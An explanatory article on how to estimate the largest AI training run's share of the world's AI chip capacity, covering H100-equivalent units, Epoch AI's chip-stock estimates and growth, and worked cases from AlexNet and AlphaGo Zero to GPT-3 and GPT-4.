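# The largest AI training run as a share of the world's AI computing capacity

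## What it means for one training run to use a share of the world's AI chips

A training run is the computation that produces one AI model. Training a large model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips or more for weeks or months, and those chips can do nothing else during that time. The largest run at any date therefore uses some fraction of the world's supply of these chips. No company or statistical office publishes that fraction, so finding it means dividing a rough estimate of the run's size by a rough estimate of the world's chip supply.

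People ask about this share partly because it affects who can train such models. A run that needed half of the world's chips could have at most one rival of the same size at the same time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the "largest model share", which is the largest run's share of all the computation used to train the models released in a year. If that share is 5%, there is room for twenty developers at the top scale. The largest model share is different from a share of the world's chips. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a largest model share of 46% by the paper's count, but that count covers only the training of models in one database and excludes chips that were idle or doing other work.

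The share also matters for how long runs can keep growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research organisation that supplies much of the field's data, reports that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The supply of chips has grown more slowly. Runs can outgrow the supply for a while if each uses a larger share of it, but that share cannot exceed 100%.

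### Runs, chips and FLOP

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how it responds to an input. The chips process a batch of data, compute how far off the model's output was, adjust the weights slightly and go on to the next batch. The run includes only the computation that produces the final weights, not the experiments before it or inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. Kumar and Manning assume that training for release takes 40% of AI computation in 2025 and 2026, and that everything else, including experiments and inference, takes 60%.

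An AI chip is a processor built to multiply large tables of numbers, the operation that makes up most of training. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics cards, and Google's TPUs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies AI chips by their dedicated circuits for this multiplication, fast memory, support for the number formats common in AI, and use in training at least one notable model.

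The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second, and the size of a run, its training compute, is a total number of FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the formula that links the two:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed per chip × utilisation

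Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and results from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical of large runs and works through the example of iGPT-L, an image model from 2020. The model's developer reported that training took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, and with 86,400 seconds in a day, the training run used 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

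A run's total FLOP can also be estimated without knowing anything about the hardware. For the common type of language model, it is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, counting repeats. Developers sometimes disclose the size of the model and of the data but nothing about their chips, so outsiders can estimate the run's FLOP fairly well but have little idea how many chips it used.

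### One unit for different chips

AI chips differ too much in speed to compare by count alone, so estimates convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a chip that Nvidia announced in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

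The conversion to H100e uses chips' specifications, but performance on real work can differ. Pilz and colleagues give the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China. It has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, but its fast memory lets it match the H100 on some inference tasks. A share measured in H100e is therefore a share of the world's arithmetic speed, which is a better measure for training than for serving users.

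The AI compute stock is the sum of all the world's AI chips, measured in H100e. A run can only use chips that someone has installed and switched on, so its share should be calculated against the operational stock, which is smaller than cumulative sales. How much smaller depends on the delay between delivery and use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter and 12 million if it was two. A run's share would be two-thirds larger if calculated against 12 million H100e instead of 20 million.

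### Two measures of the share

The more direct measure is the **capacity share**, the fraction of the world's chips that the run occupies while it lasts:

capacity share = chips in the run (H100e) ÷ operational stock (H100e)

The **yearly-output share** compares totals of work instead:

yearly-output share = FLOP of the run ÷ (operational stock in H100e × 10^15 FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds in a year)

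The denominator is the amount of computation the world's whole stock of AI chips could perform in a year at a realistic utilisation. The figure of 10^15 is the H100's approximate peak speed, in operations per second, in 16-bit arithmetic, which has long been the usual format for training.

The two are tied together. The FLOP of the run are themselves a product of chips, speed, utilisation and time. Write that product in the numerator, and the 10^15 cancels, along with the seconds in a day. What remains is

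yearly-output share = capacity share × (days of the run ÷ 365) × (utilisation of the run ÷ utilisation of the stock)

A hypothetical 90-day run on 100,000 H100e, in a world with an operational stock of 10 million, has a capacity share of 1%. If the run and the stock both achieve 40% of peak speed, the run performs about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the stock could perform 1.26 × 10^29 in a year, so the yearly-output share is 0.25%. This is about a quarter of the capacity share because the run lasted about a quarter of a year. Nobody measures the average utilisation of the world's chips, so the yearly-output share depends on a guess. If the stock achieved 30% of peak speed and the run still achieved 40%, the share would be 0.33%.

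The capacity share is the relevant measure of who can train at the largest scale, since a developer must have all the chips at once. The yearly-output share is easier to estimate when a developer has disclosed neither chips nor dates. Converting FLOP back to chips requires assuming a training length and a utilisation. Pilz and colleagues do this for the largest runs on record, using a utilisation of 40% throughout and, where the developer gave no duration, estimating one from the trend in other runs. An error in either assumption makes the capacity share wrong too. If the invented run had lasted 180 days, its 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP would have needed only 50,000 H100e.

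The world's stock of AI chips also grows during a run. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, a pace of about 31% every 90 days. A 90-day run that starts with 1% of the world's chips and adds none therefore ends with about 0.76%. The sensible convention is to use the stock at the middle of the run in both measures, because the relation between them holds only if they use the same figure. If a developer adds chips partway through, the average number over the run replaces the starting number.

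The size of the largest data centre is a poor guide to the size of the largest training run. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the biggest company-owned systems had about ten times the computing speed that the largest reported runs required. A run can also be spread over more than one site. Developers trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

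### Checks from power and money

Electricity use provides an independent check on the capacity share, because data centre owners often disclose their power when they will not disclose how many chips they have. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's manual multiplies the chip's draw by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 to include cooling and other losses in the building. This gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 138 megawatts for a run on 100,000 chips. If all 10 million chips in the world's stock were H100s, they would draw 13.8 gigawatts, and the run's share of power would again be 1%.

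Real stocks of AI chips mix older and newer models, and the newer ones do more computing per watt. By the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the computing equipment for an installed H100 uses 1,453 watts. Nvidia's later GB200 uses 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, which works out to 826 watts per H100e. If a stock consisted entirely of H100s, a run on GB200s with 1% of that stock's computing capacity would use less than 0.6% of its power.

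A share based on power also comes out about double what it should be if it divides the power of a whole data centre by the power of the world's AI chips alone. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's stock of AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts. That is about 670 watts per H100 equivalent, close to the rating of a bare H100, because Epoch AI's worldwide power figures cover only the chips, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much.

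A run's share of the year's spending on AI computing is a check on its share of the year's output, because spending, like FLOP, adds up over time. The hypothetical run uses 216 million H100e-hours. At $1.95 an hour, Epoch AI's central estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, it would cost about $420 million. The matching total is the cost of renting the world's entire stock of AI chips for a year at similar prices. Using what the world paid to buy the chips instead would mix rental costs with purchase costs.

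Epoch AI has estimated the size of OpenAI's whole fleet both from power and from cloud spending. The estimates for the end of 2025 agreed closely, at 1.74 million H100e from power and 1.64 million from spending. Those for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000. A gap of a third is about what one should expect when the inputs are annual totals and the fleet is growing several-fold a year.

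### How the share changes over time

Because the capacity share is a quotient of products, its growth is too. Let g stand for the factor by which a quantity multiplies in a year. Then

g(capacity share) = g(FLOP of the largest run) ÷ [g(length of run) × g(utilisation of run) × g(stock)]

The rule has no separate term for better chips because the stock and the run are both measured in H100e, so faster chips already raise both figures. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips per run grows 1.69× a year, but that rate isn't directly comparable to the growth of a stock measured in H100e. Multiplying it by the growth in speed per chip, 1.41×, gives a comparable rate of about 2.4× a year.

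The rule also shows how a run's FLOP can outgrow the stock every year while its share of the chips barely changes. Suppose that each year the largest run's FLOP grow 5×, its length 1.5×, its utilisation 1.1× and the stock 3×. The last three multiply to 4.95, so the capacity share grows by 5/4.95, or about 1% a year. If the stock's utilisation stays at 40%, the invented run then develops as follows.

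| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP of the run | 3.1 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 203 days |
| Utilisation of the run | 40% | 48% |
| Chips in the run | 100,000 H100e | 918,000 H100e |
| Operational stock | 10 million H100e | 90 million H100e |
| Capacity share | 1% | 1.02% |
| Yearly-output share | 0.25% | 0.69% |

The computation used by the largest training run has grown 25-fold, while the capacity of the world's AI chips has grown ninefold, so the run's share of their yearly output has nearly tripled. The run occupies almost the same fraction of the world's chips as before, but it uses them for more than twice as long and gets closer to their full speed.

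These growth factors are round numbers, but realistic. In a mid-2025 analysis of training durations, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power behind the largest runs was growing 2.4× a year and the stock of Nvidia chips 2.3×, which would leave the share almost flat. A regression in the same analysis gives 3.2× for the runs, at which the share would grow about 1.4× a year. So it is not obvious from the headline rates which way the share is moving.

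Developers cannot keep making up the difference with longer runs. A developer in the middle of a very long run is stuck with ageing chips and methods, while a rival who starts later can use better ones. Epoch AI estimates that making a run longer stops being worthwhile at about nine months. Once run length stops growing, its factor in the rule becomes 1. If the other numbers are unchanged, the capacity share then has to rise by about half every year to sustain the same growth in FLOP.

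### The trouble with number formats

The work a chip does for one FLOP depends on how many binary digits, or bits, it uses to store each number. Fewer bits make the numbers less precise but reduce the work per operation. Nvidia (2022) rated the H100 at about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. Training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s and has since begun to move to 8-bit.

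The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit speed matters little for the stock of chips. Nvidia's older A100 has about 0.31 of the H100's speed in either format, so its value in H100e is the same in both. The exception is chips with no 8-bit mode. Epoch AI divides their 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, so they count for half of what they would in a 16-bit comparison.

Number format matters a good deal for the run, because Epoch AI's totals of training compute aren't adjusted for it. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can perform twice the FLOP on the same chips in the same time. The capacity share stays the same, but the yearly-output share doubles if its denominator still assumes 10^15 FLOP per second per H100e. Anyone who estimates the number of chips from an 8-bit run's training compute but assumes 16-bit will get twice the true number. The invented run's 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP would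 have needed only 50,000 H100e in 8-bit at the same utilisation. In the growth rule, the switch multiplies the denominator by up to two, once, in the year it happens.

The H100's data sheet can be misleading. Nvidia's current specifications list 1,979 teraFLOP per second (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second) for 16-bit and 3,958 for 8-bit, but these figures assume a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications. Ordinary training does not use the shortcut, and without it both figures are half as large. Epoch AI defines an H100e by the 8-bit speed without the shortcut, 1,979 teraFLOP per second, which is the same number Nvidia lists for 16-bit with the shortcut.

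The numeric format used in the largest training runs is often unknown. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) could identify the format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and projected that 8-bit training might become standard around 2028. The documentation for Epoch AI's chip database describes 8-bit formats as already widely used for training at the major laboratories. Both could be true if the largest developers adopted 8-bit training first, as they have tended to do with new formats, but those developers also publish the least about their methods.

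## How the world's stock of AI chips is estimated

Chip companies publish their revenue but rarely the number of AI chips they have sold. Epoch AI, whose sales database is the main source for the size of the world's stock, therefore divides revenue from AI chips by an estimated price per chip, then converts the result into H100e. The details vary by company because each discloses different information.

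### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's accounts are the most informative. Every quarter the company reports revenue from "compute", which is mostly AI chips and the servers around them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each model's revenue by its price, taken from press reports and analysts. In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation after the H100. At about $37,000 each, that is roughly 300,000 chips. Two of the three months fell in 2024, so about 200,000 of the chips belong to the last calendar quarter of that year. At 2.53 H100e each, they come to about 500,000 H100e, close to the 508,333 in Epoch AI's table.

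The estimate depends as much on the mix of chip models sold as on their prices. A billion dollars of Nvidia revenue corresponds to about 35,000 H100e if it came from H100s at 2024 prices, and about 68,000 if it came from Blackwell chips.

Nvidia's shipment figures provide a check on Epoch AI's model. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The model's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In H100e, the model's total is about 7% below Huang's if all the Blackwell chips were the standard version. Some were probably a weaker version, which would narrow the gap.

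Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products, so the estimate starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year. About two-thirds of this came from custom AI chips, and Meta accounted for roughly $1 billion of that, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. TPU prices aren't published, so Epoch AI estimates them by adding up the cost of the parts and assuming that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the selling price. On that assumption, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The result for 2024 is about 2.2 million TPUs, but only 0.73 million H100e, because most were small. The estimated mix of TPU models is based largely on conversations with experts.

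The estimate for Amazon has changed the most. In an earlier version of the method, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) started from two data centres that Amazon had built for Anthropic, which held an estimated 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It assumed these were about half of all Trainium2s, which gave a total of 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. Although the old estimate was almost twice the new one, the cut removed only about 0.74 million H100e, or nearly 4% of the world total at the end of 2025.

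The other makers account for less of the total. AMD disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it usually reports them together with its ordinary processors, so their share of later revenue is a guess. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on analysts' figures, which imply about 800,000 chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. Using the lower figure would reduce the estimated world total at the end of 2025 by only about 2%. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that Epoch AI added later, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, each with roughly a quarter of the computing power of an H100.

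For a single chip model in a single quarter, Epoch AI's 90% intervals mostly extend about 1.5× in either direction. The totals are firmer than that. The central estimates for the third quarter of 2025 add up to 3.9 million H100e. Adding up the low ends of the intervals instead gives 3.2 million, and adding up the high ends gives 4.7 million. So even if every estimate were wrong in the same direction, the quarter's total would be off by about 20%. (Amazon's chips have no interval in the table, so this slightly understates the range.)

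Data centres offer a cruder check. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The world's stock must be at least as large as the stock at those sites, but at 44% of the estimated total, this minimum could only help detect a very large overcount.

### From chips sold to chips running

Chips appear in sales data before they can be used. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months to install chips after delivery. Epoch AI notes that this had fallen to weeks by late 2025. But Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, well before a data centre receives them, so the delay from recorded sale to first use is longer than the installation time. One quarter is a reasonable central assumption for this delay, and two quarters is a cautious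 one.

The faster the stock grows, the more this delay matters. If the stock multiplies by g each year and chips take L years to come into use, then

running stock = sold stock × g^(−L)

If the stock of chips sold grows 3× a year, 76% of all chips ever sold are running when the lag between sale and installation is one quarter, and 58% when it is two. At 2.6× a year, the figures are 79% and 62%. These fractions stay constant as long as the lag and the growth rate do, so assuming the wrong lag changes the estimated level of a training run's share but not its trend. If installation has become faster, as CoreWeave's experience suggests, the running stock has grown slightly faster than the stock sold.

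The lag varies by maker. Amazon also described its "landed" chips as fully subscribed, so they may already have been running. For Google, the estimates count chips when Broadcom makes them.

### The years before 2022

Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, around the start of 2023 for Google and in 2024 for other companies. Adding up these sales gives a world stock of 0.28 million H100e at the end of 2022, but that total omits all chips sold before the data begin. It would make a run on 10,000 H100e appear to use 3.5% of the stock, which is far too high.

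An older estimate from Epoch AI, made in early 2025, fills part of the gap by covering the installed stock of Nvidia chips back to 2017. Epoch AI worked out what the chips in the AI computing clusters it knew about had cost, which came to about 20% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. It assumed that the other 80% was spent on the same mix of chips, allowed three months for installation, and subtracted chips that had probably failed. The results are in 16-bit FLOP per second. Dividing them by 10^15 gives about 54,000 H100e at the end of 2019 and 3.9 million at the end of 2024.

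The two series overlap, but their estimates for 2022 differ by more than a factor of two. In the older series, the installed capacity of the A100's generation grew by about 0.52 million H100e in 2022. In the newer one, Nvidia sold only 0.23 million H100e of A100s and their Chinese variant. The most likely reason is that the two series assume different prices. The older method starts from list prices and lowers them by 30% a year, while the newer one uses $10,000–15,000 per A100, and a lower price means more chips for the same revenue. The gap had mostly closed by the end of 2024, when the older series had 3.9 million H100e installed and the newer one had 3.5 million H100e of Nvidia chips sold by the end of the previous quarter.

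The older series also leaves out Google's TPUs, which Epoch AI warned might provide as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips. That looks too high for later years, since Google accounted for only about 15% of capacity in the 2023 sales data, but it can't be ruled out for 2019 or 2020. The true stock in those years could plausibly be from half to double the Nvidia estimate.

### The stock from 2019 to September 2026

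The table below combines the two series. Nvidia had sold about 0.42 million H100e by the end of 2021, according to the older estimate. The table adds these to the newer data for 2022 and 2023 but omits them from the end of 2024 onward, because they would add only about 6% to the chips sold by then and 2% a year later. All figures are in millions of H100e.

| End of | Sold | Plausible range | Running, one-quarter lag | Running, two-quarter lag | Basis |
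|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.13 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Older series, Nvidia only |
| December 2020 | 0.18 | 0.09–0.35 | 0.14 | 0.11 | Older series, Nvidia only |
| December 2021 | 0.42 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.33 | 0.27 | Older series, Nvidia only |
| December 2022 | 0.70 | 0.5–1.4 | 0.61 | 0.54 | Both series joined |
| December 2023 | 2.0 | 1.6–2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | Both series joined |
| December 2024 | 6.7 | 5.4–8.8 | 4.9 | 3.5 | Sales data |
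| June 2025 | 12 | 10–16 | 9.3 | 6.7 | Sales data |
| December 2025 | 20 | 16–26 | 16 | 12 | Sales data |
| June 2026 | 33 | 25–45 | 26 | 20 | Extrapolated |
| September 2026 | 42 | 30–60 | 33 | 26 | Extrapolated |

The ranges are judgements, not statistical intervals. From 2024, they allow for a 20% error in the sales estimates and, at the upper end, another 10% for chips from makers that Epoch AI doesn't track. The ranges cover chips sold. The number of chips running is uncertain by a similar proportion, and the lag between sale and use adds further uncertainty. Growth in 2022 probably looks slow partly because the estimate joins two data series, and the older one seems to overcount A100s.

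The figures for 2024 and 2025 are sums of the central estimates in Epoch AI's quarterly table from January 2026, adjusted for a later reduction in the estimate for Amazon's chips. For September 2025, the adjustment lowers the total from 16.5 million to 16.0 million H100e, the figure Epoch AI gave in May 2026. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists sales by maker for the last quarter of 2025 that add up to 4.5 million H100e, about two-thirds of it from Nvidia. Adding these sales gives 20.5 million H100e by the end of the year, in line with Epoch AI's rounded figure of 20 million.

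The 2026 figures are extrapolated from Epoch AI's estimate that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5× a year, or about 26% a quarter. Growth at that rate from 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 gives sales of 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2026, and a total stock of about 42 million at the end of September. The total isn't very sensitive to the growth rate, since it would be 40 million at 2× a year and between 44 and 45 million at 3×.

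Other figures give this some support. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6× in a year. If that refers to the stock, 16 million in September 2025 becomes about 41.5 million a year later. The same page puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e. Google's chips made up 22% of the capacity sold in the last quarter of 2025, and if that share still held, total sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about 9.3 million. But TPU shipments had doubled since the second quarter, for which the same reasoning gives only 4.6 million instead of 7.1 million. Google's share evidently varies too much for this to be a strong check.

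The stock of AI chips running at the end of 2026 depends mostly on chips that companies had bought by September. It should be about 42 million H100 equivalents (H100e) if chips start running one quarter after purchase, or 33 million if they take two quarters.

### Growth of the stock and growth of sales

Published growth rates for AI computing capacity range from 2.3× to 6× a year, mainly because they measure different things over different periods.

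| Growth per year | What grows | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | Installed stock, Nvidia only, failed chips subtracted | 2019–2024 |
| 3.3× | Capacity sold per quarter | 2022–2025 |
| About 6× | Capacity sold per quarter | 2023 |
| 2.5× | Capacity sold per quarter | From 2024 to late 2026 |
| About 3× | Total stock sold to date | 2025 |

Epoch AI's annual growth figure of 3.3× comes from a trend line through quarterly sales, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×, although Epoch AI presents it as the growth of "total available computing capacity". The trend also includes the surge of 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Applying the figure to the stock of September 2025 would give 53 million H100e a year later instead of 42 million, and would underestimate a run's share by about a fifth.

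Sales are additions to the stock, so the two are linked:

growth of the stock in a year = 1 + (capacity sold during the year ÷ stock at the start)

In 2025 companies sold about 13.7 million H100e, on top of the 6.7 million they had sold before, which roughly tripled the stock. Annual sales grew by less, about 2.7×, because each year's sales had become so large relative to all earlier sales that the stock could grow faster than sales did. If sales growth stays at 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will settle at 2.5× too, and the estimates for 2026 are already close to that.

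A run whose computing power grows 2.5× a year would therefore have lost ground in 2025 and would roughly hold its share in 2026.

In October 2026, Epoch AI found some evidence that sales growth was slowing further, but it was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but hadn't recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

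Missing data on early chips distorts the stock's estimated growth even more than its estimated size. Leaving out chips from before 2022 makes the stock seem to grow 5.6× in 2023, rather than about 2.8×. A training run that kept the same number of chips through that year would then seem to lose more than four-fifths of its share, when it really lost about two-thirds.

### Missing makers, retired chips and peak speed

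The sales data for 2022 and 2023 contain no chips from AMD, Amazon or Huawei. Epoch AI considers this omission minor and puts these makers at under 10% of production in early 2024, but its own central quarterly estimates put them at about 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024, and still about a fifth after the cut to Amazon's chips. Their sales may have been much smaller a year earlier, but the estimated stock at the end of 2023 is more likely to be too low than too high, so its range in the table extends further upwards.

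The latest data still leave out some makers. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, though most are probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft also has its own chips, and Intel, Cerebras and Groq sell theirs. Epoch AI thinks all of these together make up less than 10% of the world's stock, partly because a company as large in this market as AMD or Amazon would be hard to overlook. As of February 2026, Epoch AI also left out Amazon's newer Trainium3 because it lacked evidence on volumes. The count deliberately excludes gaming graphics cards, which developers can use for small-scale AI work but don't use to train the largest models.

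On the other hand, the sales data include chips that have since been retired, which makes the estimate too high. No one knows how long AI chips last. For its older series, Epoch AI drew on two studies of large systems. One found that each chip failed about once every 2.9 years. The other, of Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, recorded 268 chip-related failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one every nine years per chip. Not all of these failures were permanent, and Epoch AI settled on an average life of five years. For recent dates, lifespan hardly matters because sales have grown so fast. Chips from 2022 and earlier made up only about 3.5% of everything sold by the end of 2025, so removing them all would hardly change the total. Retirements matter more for the early 2020s, when a larger part of the stock was old.

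Peak speed also overstates how useful some chips are for training, which is harder to correct for. Epoch AI classes several TPU models as optimised for inference, and Nvidia's H20, the slowed-down chip for China, is also a poor choice for a large training run. These chips make up about 16% of the capacity sold by September 2025. Excluding them would raise the largest run's share of the stock by about a fifth. The correction should be no larger than that, because chips optimised for inference can still train models.

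The choice of measure also affects estimated growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6×, because newer chips also have better memory and chip-to-chip communication. Those improvements help training too, but mostly by raising utilisation, which the calculation of a run's share already treats separately.

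## 2012 to 2022: from a few graphics cards to GPT-4

Histories of large training runs usually start with AlexNet, an image-recognition model from the University of Toronto that won a major competition in 2012 and drew much of the field to neural networks. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards made for computer games. Epoch AI's table of models and their training hardware lists the run at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Each card had a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so the total implies that the cards ran at about 31% of their peak speed on average, which is plausible.

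AlexNet wasn't quite the largest run of its day. The same table lists a Google model from July 2012 at 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP, and a Google language model from 2007, trained on 1,500 machines, at 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

AlexNet's share of the world's AI chips cannot be calculated meaningfully, because estimates of the stock begin in 2017 and exclude gaming cards. The two gaming cards used to train it had a combined speed of about 0.3% of a single H100's. Nvidia was selling such cards by the million, so counting them would put the run's share below one in a million.

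### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go by having it play itself. DeepMind reported two runs, one of three days and one of about 40 days with a larger network, but didn't disclose how many chips generated the games.

Outsiders worked it out from the number of games. In the three-day run the program played 4.9 million games, at 0.4 seconds a move. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, which uses rental prices from March 2018, assumes 211 moves per game:

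4,900,000 games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ÷ 259,200 seconds in three days = 1,595 machines

With four Google TPUs in each machine, that makes 6,380 TPUs. *Zero performance*, a post on a mailing list about computer Go, gives "1500+" TPUs for the same job, plus 64 GPUs for the training itself. The lower figure may come from counting each machine as one TPU. For the 40-day run, which produced 29 million games, the same method gives about 2,800 TPUs if a move still took 0.4 seconds, or about 5,700 if the larger network took twice as long.

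The total computation is easier to pin down. DeepMind published the dimensions of the network, which imply about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP to evaluate one position, and the program made about 1,600 evaluations per move:

29,000,000 games × 211 moves × 1,600 evaluations × 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP = 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP

AlphaGo Zero used slightly more computation than GPT-3 did almost three years later. The stock of AI chips grew a lot in between, so AlphaGo Zero must have used a larger share of the computation the existing stock could do in a year, even though nobody knows how large the stock was at either time.

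AlphaGo Zero's share is hard to estimate. In Epoch AI's older series, the Nvidia chips installed in the third quarter of 2017 total only about 1,900 H100e. First-generation TPUs could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 5,700 of them come to about 265 H100e, or 14% of that stock. But the series doesn't include TPUs, which the run used. It is also unreliable this far back, since it shows Nvidia's Volta chips in use in the first quarter of 2017, before Nvidia had announced any.

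### How fast the largest runs grew

The main study of growth in this period, published by Epoch AI in 2024, defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The training compute of these models grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9× to 5.7×. Calculating the rate from only AlexNet and GPT-4, using their publication dates, gives almost the same result, 5.4× a year.

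Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth slowed around 2018, to 4.2× a year (3.6× to 4.9×). This estimate excludes AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master because most of their computation went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3× a year, because later growth is then measured from a much higher peak.

Epoch AI suggests that growth slowed because a "compute overhang" ran out. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly on modest clusters. Training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to arrive. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, and the date of the slowdown is uncertain by more than a year in either direction.

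### GPT-3's share in 2020

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Epoch AI's hardware table lists its training run at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP on 10,000 Nvidia V100s. The chip count is probably an upper limit, because OpenAI wrote that it trained the model on part of a cluster provided by Microsoft, and Microsoft announced that the whole cluster had 10,000 GPUs.

OpenAI didn't say how long the run took. At full speed, 10,000 V100s would have finished in 2.9 days, but at 20–30% utilisation they would have needed 10 to 14 days.

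In Epoch AI's older series, the installed stock of Nvidia chips was about 66,000 H100e at the end of March 2020. The calculation below assumes 30% utilisation of that stock.

- Speed of the cluster: 10,000 × 1.25 × 10^14 = 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 1,250 H100e
- **Capacity share:** 1,250 ÷ 66,000 = 1.9%
- Output of the stock in a year: 66,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 31,536,000 seconds = 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP
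- **Yearly-output share:** 3.1 × 10^23 ÷ 6.2 × 10^26 = 0.05%

All speeds here are for 16-bit arithmetic, as in the older series. The length of the run is unknown, but neither share depends on it, because the run's chips and its FLOP were estimated separately.

The capacity share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.8%, because the true stock could have been half or double the Nvidia figure and the run could have used far fewer chips. About 3,200 V100s would have been enough for a one-month run at 30% utilisation. The yearly-output share doesn't depend on how many chips the run used, and ranges from 0.02% to 0.15% if the stock's utilisation was between 20% and 40%.

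### GPT-4's share in 2022

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has never published its training compute or the number of chips used. The widely repeated figure of 25,000 A100s goes back to *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), a report in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis that cites "many sources" without naming them. A year later, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), in the same newsletter, gave a lower count of about 20,000 A100s, running for 90 to 100 days and using 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's table lists 25,000 chips and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) also gives 90 to 100 days. These figures may well all come from the same leak, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

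The figures are at least consistent with one another. Over 95 days, 25,000 A100s at full speed would have performed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 33%. With 20,000 chips, it would be 41%. Both are plausible, but 33% is more plausible. Patel and Nishball report that laboratories were reaching 40% in 16-bit arithmetic on very large runs in 2024, with newer chips. To reach 41%, OpenAI would have had to match that two years earlier.

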